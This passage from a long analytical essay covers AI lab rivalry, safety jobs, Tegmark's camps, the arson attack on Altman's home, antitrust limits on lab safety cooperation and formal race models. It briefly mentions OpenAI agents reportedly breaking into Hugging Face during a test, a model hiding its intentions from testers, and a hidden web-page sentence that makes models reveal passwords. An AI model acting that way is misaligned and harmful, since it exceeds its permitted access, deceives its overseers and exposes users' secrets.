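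Readers objected more to Alfour's evidence than to his theory. One pointed out that the letter was mainly about fossil fuels, and that an organisation signing with 600 others may have accepted wording it didn't fully support. He added that even proof that Greenpeace opposes nuclear power would not show that it does the climate more harm than good. He wanted critics of real people and organisations to cite sources as journalists do. He thought almost every group that argues about politics sets its standards for criticising outsiders too low, and that stricter standards make a community's criticism more effective. He said he would have accepted an attack twice as harsh if Alfour had substantiated it.

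Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour. A community that requires careful sourcing for criticism but not for praise will think too well of everyone it discusses. As an example, he cited the most popular answer in an old LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, which recommended that people who took safety seriously consider working there. His opponent read the same discussion as mixed, and said that recommending people work at a company isn't the same as endorsing it.

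Alfour is right about the imbalance, but it doesn't justify sloppy criticism. A community can ask for equally good evidence when someone vouches for a lab. Another commenter added a practical reason for care, warning that a movement may become just the enemy the other side wants if it attacks that side's policies without learning its arguments.

### Should worried people take safety jobs at labs?

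Christiano's research counts against the view that safety work inside a lab is harmless. Alfour says people could have predicted what happened if they had thought of OpenAI as an enemy, because a company racing to build superintelligence will use all its research, including research labelled "safety", to build better products.

One case in the dispute involved 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. Its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to work on the world's most pressing problems. A critic wrote privately to the staff, pointing out that some of these jobs were in IT support or product engineering. The board didn't warn applicants about the companies' part in the AI race, and it described Anthropic in flattering terms. Nine months later 80,000 Hours had taken down one of the jobs and changed little else, so the critic published the complaint.

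The critic thought that even genuine safety jobs might help the labs, because talented people add to a lab's capacity and the lab can advertise their work to attract other idealistic engineers and to argue that it needs no stricter rules. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the Lightcone offices where many safety researchers worked, thought Anthropic's plan amounted to good people gaining influence by building powerful AI, and that such a plan is only as good as those people. He said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud.

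A defender of safety jobs at AI labs asked whether the critic would prefer labs to spend less on safety, or to hire people who worried less. The defender saw value even in a job with little power, because the employee would learn what the lab was doing and could use that knowledge later. Capabilities researchers would probably take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. If the lab behaved recklessly, the employee could blow the whistle or leave a record of internal objections. If the company's politics changed, someone who had already thought about the problem would be there.

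The critic's view depended on whether employees would speak out. The critic had seen little sign of it and asked, "If not now, when?" Little evidence has emerged since then. According to Tegmark, someone at a leading company said he would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied beneath the post that nobody there should feel afraid to sign, and that, as far as he knew, colleagues who had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had faced no pushback. Another commenter suspected that people feared how the company might treat them later, which a colleague can't know for certain.

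The two cases apply to different jobs. Someone who tests unreleased models for dangerous behaviour gets access that outsiders struggle to get, while someone who maintains laptops gets almost none and still helps the company grow. Research that makes a model more obedient is hard to classify because it may both reduce danger and improve the product. But some people object to any job at a lab. Critch says he has met dozens of people around LessWrong who would consider working at OpenAI a betrayal of the community, though a safety researcher in Berkeley was surprised to hear it.

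### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks this disagreement has already divided the field into what he calls Camp A and Camp B. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country built it first. Camp B wants nobody to race, because the result could be tyranny, loss of control or extinction. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to prefer binding safety standards like those for medicines, which would prohibit superintelligence until it could meet them.

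Members of both camps could sign the 2023 statement because it only warned of the danger. The 2025 statement asked for a prohibition, which divided them, as Tegmark intended. He finds that most people, including senior decision-makers, think everyone is simply for or against AI. One supporter said more bluntly that the word "safety" had kept people who wanted to prevent superintelligence allied with people who wanted to build it. To help nervous employees switch camps, Tegmark offered to record their promises to sign if five or ten others from the same company did.

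Several readers agreed that the distinction was real but disliked being invited to choose a side. One feared that naming the groups would harden them and discourage more complicated views. Another proposed a third group for people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe, and who try to ensure that both efforts get enough resources. A critic called that group "fake" because he believed that almost everyone who claims to belong to it really supports racing. This was a guess about their sincerity, and nobody in the exchange had data to test it. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, also warns that beliefs vary a great deal within each group, so knowing a person's group is not enough to know their views.

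Some people objected to the statement for reasons that had little to do with wanting to race. The OpenAI employee thought "superintelligence" was too vague a term to build a law on, and expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. A signatory of the 2023 statement objected to the condition about public support, arguing that seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine were good things that had once been unpopular. A reader closer to Camp A complained that its opponents had no workable plan for a treaty while Russia was at war and tension over Taiwan was rising. Defenders replied that the statement set a goal and left the means open. Biologists, for example, had paused some genetic experiments in 1975 without any law.

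*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from the same week, offers a better way to describe the disagreement. Plan 1 is to seek an international agreement to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on one and wish the other success. The post says Plan 2 seems to get far more money. If so, an extra dollar for Plan 1 might do more good, even in the view of people who doubt that it will work.

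The same author worries about people who want status or influence and have convinced themselves that their own lab must win. These people often share offices and friends with sincere supporters of Plan 2. Asking everyone which side they are on could push the sincere supporters closer to these colleagues and make them reluctant to support an agreement they would otherwise welcome. One reader countered that the plans compete to some extent, since anyone confident that alignment is easy has less reason to slow down. Tegmark's question is a good way to find out who would support a prohibition now, but it is much less useful for deciding whom to trust or work with.

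### Rules for fair opposition

Besides presenting good evidence, critics who treat a group as an opponent can show it a draft, so that it can correct mistakes and readers can see its response alongside the criticism. The critic should have the final say over what is published. OpenAI's power to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol went far beyond a right of reply. Sharing a draft is also risky, because a powerful organisation may use the time before publication to put pressure on the critic.

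Critics can also disclose their interests. Tegmark was open about being one of the people behind the 2025 statement, and the employee who argued against it made clear that he worked at OpenAI. Money can matter as much as employment, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman names as PauseAI's largest single funder. That is useful to know when he asks readers to pick a camp, though it doesn't make his account of the camps wrong.

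The rule of condemning acts but not people is hard to follow, and those being criticized may not notice the difference. A supporter of Tegmark's post said that people in Camp A were not immoral for holding their view. But he still wanted to tell them that their plan would kill everyone, and he thought that saving lives sometimes requires shaming others.

Almost everyone in the argument rejects violence. Alexander thought it was the surest way to lose all support. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that a law against superintelligence would rest on force, but says that lawful force is predictable and that people can avoid it by obeying the law, which wouldn't protect them from a lone attacker. He also claims that terrorism is less effective than nonviolence at achieving political goals.

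Peaceful lawbreaking divides the activists more. Stop AI has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and planned to argue in court that its members broke the law to prevent a greater harm. PauseAI's American branch rejects such tactics. Its head, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that after Stop AI's founders pushed for illegal protests, she "kicked them out".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas there. He had written online about extinction from AI, and officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

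AP's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said the defendant had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

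Safety groups immediately condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, rejected both violence and intimidation in a statement carried by Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of them explicitly called for violence, that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had never held a role in the group or attended its events. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group says it told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Transformer noted that many of the people celebrating the attack online came from outside the AI world.

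In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

After the attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", though Platformer observed that he and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*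 (Jordyn Abrams, 2026) also argues for calmer language.

PauseAI answers that frightened people look for something to do and, without peaceful groups to join, would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Transformer adds that decades of climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison gives PauseAI some support, but climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of named companies may kill everyone within a few years. The suspect's history fits either account, because he spent time on forums where people discussed extinction and where moderators told him violence was unacceptable.

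Organisations can at least control what their own staff say. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Transformer reports that podcast clips had surfaced in which he said burning down the labs was the right response to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learn their lives are at risk will reasonably want to shut AI down.

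## The case for keeping cooperation limited

Some critics distrust the AI labs but do not want to fight them. They want the labs to keep competing, because a company that can lose customers to a rival has a reason to treat them well, and rivals watch one another closely. They think labs should cooperate on narrow safety matters, such as warning one another about a security flaw, and decide everything else alone. Many of these critics are antitrust officials and lawyers, and antitrust law (the American term for law against agreements and conduct that restrain competition) rests on a similar idea.

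Such critics may take the danger from AI very seriously. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers sued the four men's companies over what they called an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies doing it together because they think each would then be less accountable.

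### Joint rules and smaller firms

Rules that established companies write together can keep newcomers out, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the largest labs agree that a powerful model needs $50 million of safety testing before release, and persuade cloud providers to require it. The tests would take 0.25% of annual revenue for a lab that makes $20 billion a year, but half for a start-up that makes $100 million. The public may still be better off if the tests catch real dangers, but the large labs would gain some protection from competition whether or not the tests work.

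Some critics worry that an antitrust exemption would protect AI labs from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his worry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". An antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was more measured, but pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures.

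These critics have identified an incentive but have not shown that the labs are acting on it. A company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would ask for the same exemption. Joint work can also help small firms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could pool computing power for safety tests, which would support smaller developers. A law that required $50 million of testing would burden the start-up as heavily as a private rule. The main objection to the private rule is that the start-up's competitors wrote it and voters cannot remove them.

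### Rivals as critics

Close relations between labs might also weaken criticism. A lab has a commercial reason to look for faults in a competitor's model and publicise them. If two labs share a testing programme and a release schedule, each has something to lose by embarrassing the other and has probably promised to keep some of what it learns confidential. Outside groups face similar pressure when they depend on a lab for access, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

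This argument rests on incentives, and one prominent case only partly fits it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings, so cooperation did not stop the two competitors from reporting on each other in public. Publishing might have been harder if they had also agreed when to release the models, because a bad result would have disrupted a plan that both depended on. The argument therefore applies more to joint business decisions than to joint testing.

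### What the Sherman Act prohibits

The basic American antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show that separate companies made an agreement. A lab that delays a model for its own reasons has not made one, and courts have declined to find a conspiracy merely because competitors watch and match one another. But companies can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down. The Justice Department, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, counts any "meeting of the minds" between competitors as an agreement. In a criminal case, the agreement itself is the offence, even if nobody carries it out.

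OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing without breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it would be acting alone. But OpenAI would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, and the two might then have an agreement to limit output. The promise is so vague about what would trigger it that the question may never arise.

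Courts treat some agreements between companies as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They presume that these agreements do harm and don't consider justifications. If two labs agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford safety research, that purpose would not be a defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which means examining the facts and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

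Safety does not automatically count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this decision may prevent courts and agencies from treating safety gains as an offset to lost competition. Labs would probably do better to argue that their cooperation gives customers a better product, since competition is supposed to deliver better products. For example, a model that is harder to hijack is worth more to the person using it.

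State attorneys general and private parties can bring antitrust suits, as the Justice Department and the FTC can, and private parties can claim three times their losses. Labs therefore can't rely entirely on a friendly administration in Washington. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats took five attorney general's offices from Republicans, including the one in Texas. Many of the thirteen new attorneys general had campaigned on stronger antitrust enforcement, according to Foley & Lardner's *Why State AGs Belong On Every Antitrust Risk Checklist* (2026).

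### Protections that already exist

Congress has eased antitrust law somewhat for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which grew out of a 1984 law, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, rather than three times that amount. Companies that win may recover their legal fees.

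The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. It does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of a product or divide up a market, or exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require. Its guarantee applies only to people making or performing a contract, so two safety teams that help each other informally could fall outside it. This gives labs a reason to put even friendly arrangements in writing.

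In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that companies could share technical details of a cybersecurity threat, such as the signature of an attack and how to block it, with little antitrust risk. They distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans. Congress went further a year later and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

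An exemption gives companies more protection than an agency statement does. In a statement, an agency says how it intends to use its own discretion. A judge in a private lawsuit may find the statement persuasive but doesn't have to follow it, and the next administration may change the policy. An exemption also protects companies against private plaintiffs, but only Congress can create one.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it might respond to the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers this route more onerous for labs than general guidelines, and labs whose plans changed every few weeks would find it particularly awkward. The Chamber's experts liked the idea, although one stressed that replies should be prompt.

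In 2000 the two agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, who was already an FTC commissioner. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Restoring the old text would do little for the largest labs. Its "safety zones" applied when the partners held at most 20% of a market, or when at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A project that included all the leading labs would have difficulty meeting either condition.

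### Three agreements under these rules

Sharing descriptions of security flaws is the easy case. Suppose a lab discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page can make AI models reveal a user's passwords. It sends its competitors the sentence, the signs that somebody has used it, and a fix. This reveals nothing about prices or release dates and doesn't restrict what any company sells. The 2014 statement covers almost exactly this kind of exchange.

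The existing rules cover some model flaws more clearly than others. A model that hides its intentions from testers is dangerous, but lawyers could dispute whether it is a cybersecurity threat. Felstead sees some merit in reading the 2015 Act broadly enough to include relevant AI research, but would prefer Congress to say so. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". Without such a law, labs that exchanged a description of the deceptive model would have to rely on the rule of reason, under which the exchange would probably be legal.

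It is less certain how courts would treat labs that test each other's unreleased models. The testing itself looks lawful, because the 1993 Act expressly covers the "experimental production and testing of models", and although Congress was not thinking of language models, the words fit them well enough. The difficulty is that a team that borrows a competitor's model three months before its release, to check it for dangerous skills, will also find out how well it writes software. If the team's own product managers hear that the new model is disappointing, they may postpone a planned price cut, and customers would then pay more even though nobody had agreed to raise prices.

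OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models in their 2025 exercise, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. Labs could reduce the legal risk by having a separate team run the tests, forbidding it to talk to product staff, and sharing only the safety results. They could also have an outside evaluator test both models. But the engineers who best understand a strange behaviour may be the ones building the next product, and these precautions could exclude them from the tests. Felstead thinks courts would quite possibly uphold most such collaboration under the rule of reason, but that may not satisfy a company's lawyers when the penalty is triple damages.

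Agreements to delay a release are legally difficult. Suppose two labs plan to launch in June, discover that both models can help an amateur attack a power grid, and agree to wait until September. The delay may well serve the public, but the labs have also agreed to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se. The 1993 Act doesn't protect such agreements, and the 2014 statement covers only the exchange of information. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a plaintiff could describe a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

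The two labs could argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply to them, since courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar arrangement, or to an industry that needs common rules to have a product at all. Sports leagues are the standard example of such an industry, because teams can't sell a match without agreeing on how to play it. But an AI lab can sell a model without its competitors' consent. Felstead thinks labs would have a somewhat better argument if an independent auditor used objective tests to decide when a model was too dangerous. Even then, one company's failed test would keep another company's product off the market.

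Felstead wants Congress to amend the 1993 Act to allow output restrictions that companies can link to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. The amendment would cover the power grid example, but it would be harder to apply to a general agreement to develop AI more slowly, because there would be no particular flaw to fix and no obvious end date.

The subscribers' lawsuit may test some of these points, but the plaintiffs must show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement, rather than several people holding the same opinion, and that they were harmed. In a separate case this year, a federal judge dismissed claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search engines, because the consumers offered no evidence that they would otherwise have had better options, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*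 (2026). AI subscribers may find it just as hard to show what models they would have had without a slowdown.

The three agreements would probably rank in the same order in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on technical development, which would count against a joint slowdown. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided they restrict competition no more than necessary. A European Commission regulation also exempts some joint research, on the theory that partners with complementary skills are likely to achieve more together. But European enforcers can act without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing software that sets prices, reports a senior Commission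 official's view that concerted practices or an exchange of information would be enough. Labs that test each other's unreleased models would therefore need to be at least as careful in Europe about what their staff learn.

### The argument over a waiver in autumn 2026

Well before the lawsuit, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination current law allows, in a 2024 submission to a federal agency. Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay. He wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, 2026; same article as Huamani). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

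Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and he compared this to the way airlines cooperate on safety. His remarks appear in Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. They suggest that antitrust law had not stopped the labs from talking, but they don't show which subjects the labs' lawyers had ruled out.

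FTC Chair Ferguson said he would be deeply sceptical of any exemption from antitrust law, and accused the companies of asking for barriers to entry. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both stricter safety rules and permission to agree on limits among themselves. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thought that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same years, said that AI companies didn't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that legitimate safety work required no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

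Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division that autumn, took a softer line. He said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidelines for AI, and he promised a meeting to any lab with a concern. As of 17 September, he said, nobody had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

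Some of this disagreement came from people using "safety cooperation" to mean different things. Kanter's reassurance works well for security flaws and probably for most joint testing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But Amodei also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace, and a lab that took "no exemption needed" as permission to do that would make a serious mistake.

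Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. They did not want to involve Congress, which might lock in a rule that new technology would soon make obsolete. One dissenter thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, because otherwise companies might weaken competition one small agreement at a time. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts or say how many replied, so the survey is only a rough indication of what specialists think.

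The agencies do not appear to have issued such guidance by early December 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) published a document on AI on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors will assess companies' internal compliance programmes. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that prosecutors may ask what an AI system has permission to do, how the company tracks its risks and how managers respond to incidents. The document creates no new legal obligations, and Smalley's account does not mention agreements between competitors.

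A legal requirement to delay dangerous models would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. One of the Chamber's experts favoured regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown their incentives would not make them keep it safe. But the Justice Department announced in December that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. A lab can still slow down on its own if it is willing to lose customers to labs that don't.

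## Whether competition lowers safety and whether rivals can agree to slow down

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead as well as its customers. How much it can slow down for safety without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is and on how much risk its rivals would take to beat it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model built around these two quantities. Because enmity is one of its variables, the model offers an unusually direct way to examine whether hostility between rivals is dangerous.

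### A race with a number for enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the chance that its AI will work as intended rather than cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

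Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could be above 1, so that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but they don't analyse that case.

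Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the trailing team holds back, the leader wins and its AI works with probability s, so the trailing team can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the trailing team must close the gap by cutting its own safety level to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − d, and since it values its own success at 1, that is also what it can expect. It will hold back as long as

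s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

Multiplying out and cancelling s gives se ≤ d, or s ≤ d/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d/e is 1 or more. The paper gives the same result without writing out the inequality.

If one team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it tried a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with one just under 0.3. The two would then take turns cutting precautions to get ahead until the rival had none left to cut. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and there is no disaster. The teams' capabilities are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how much the teams would mind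 losing.

Only the trailing team's enmity counts in this calculation. Even a leader with no ill will has to cut its precautions if the team behind it would take large risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

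Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows both teams' capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Publicly revealing the gap between AI teams can lead them to drop precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A team that doesn't know its position only slightly improves its chance of winning with each precaution it drops, and if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit. Once the gap is public, the trailing team knows exactly how far it must cut precautions to win. A team with a big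 lead is safe from this, but a team that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions without risking its lead.

However, if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, the race can be more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability than when everything is public. The number of teams also affects the risk. When everything is public and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

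In 2013 the authors thought that real AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that labs publish benchmark scores for each new model and rivals can test it on the day of its release. Returning to ignorance would also have a drawback, since the authors note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Labs that have agreed to slow down will want to know whether the others are doing so.

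### What the model leaves out

The paper lists several of its own simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, nobody is unsure how safe a project is, and the teams go straight to the end of the bargaining process without learning along the way. A more serious problem is the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. Real labs build one model after another, and a lab in fourth place can cause a disaster too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a model in which research itself creates a danger for everyone. It also includes a delay between building a capability and deploying it, and assumes that profits and risks come only with deployment. That last assumption looks doubtful after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

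Armstrong and colleagues also give teams no reward for being careful, whereas Anthropic assumes in its strategy that there is one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it to compete. He says he asks recruits who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

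If he is right, precautions slow a company less than the model assumes, because they attract talented people who make up some of the lost time. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to run both races at once. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so copying them does little to make up for building superintelligence sooner. The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own recollection, and it concerns practices that are easy for a rival to copy, so it is weak evidence about whether a rival would copy a six-month delay.

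The teams in the model have already decided to race, but real teams may still be deciding whether to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. If it races, they may wrongly conclude that restraint on both sides was never possible, and the expectation of a race then brings one about. The paper pointed to three signs that no full race was under way: governments were investing only modest sums in advanced AI, staff still moved between labs and countries, and anyone could download many strong models. By September 2026, when Donald Trump was saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," this evidence had become less convincing.

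Changing what the winner gets could also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner will give some of its profit to good causes, a company has less reason to fear a rival's victory and less to gain from its own. The promise could therefore have a similar effect to lower enmity, even if the companies dislike each other as much as ever.

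### When rivals can escape a race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Trust can't solve this, because even a lab that was certain its rival would slow down would gain a point by racing.

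In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. The three identify five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it is confident that the others will cooperate, it expects to gain a lot if everyone does, it expects to suffer if nobody does, it would lose little by cooperating alone, and it would gain little by taking advantage of companies that cooperate.

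Some of these conditions help only when others are in place. In the example of the two labs, if customers or regulators impose a penalty worth 2 points on a lab that races while its rival slows, that lab scores 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too. Trust then becomes useful, because a lab will do better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The game becomes a version of the stag hunt, in which suspicion alone can prevent two willing groups from cooperating.

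Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. The first is for companies and policymakers to correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that a rival doesn't care about safety. The second is for companies to work together on shared research and engineering problems. The third is for them to open more of their work to suitable oversight, which would give competitors a reason to believe their promises. The fourth is for governments, customers and others to reward companies that meet high safety standards. Only the fourth directly changes what a company gains by refusing to cooperate, so it is the most important of the four if the labs really are in a prisoner's dilemma.

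Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have since sorted races between two players into four kinds, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Both players pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the trailing player races to catch up. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei treats the contest with China as Subversion, since he wants to slow American AI while restricting China's supply of chips. In the researchers' model, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe. On that view, showing Beijing records of dangerous incidents might help more than further chip controls.

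### Promises to stop, and what became of them

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that is close to success, and to help it instead. The Charter says that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, this promise would be very valuable, because a leader could take full precautions, however small its lead, if it knew that the team behind would never overtake it.

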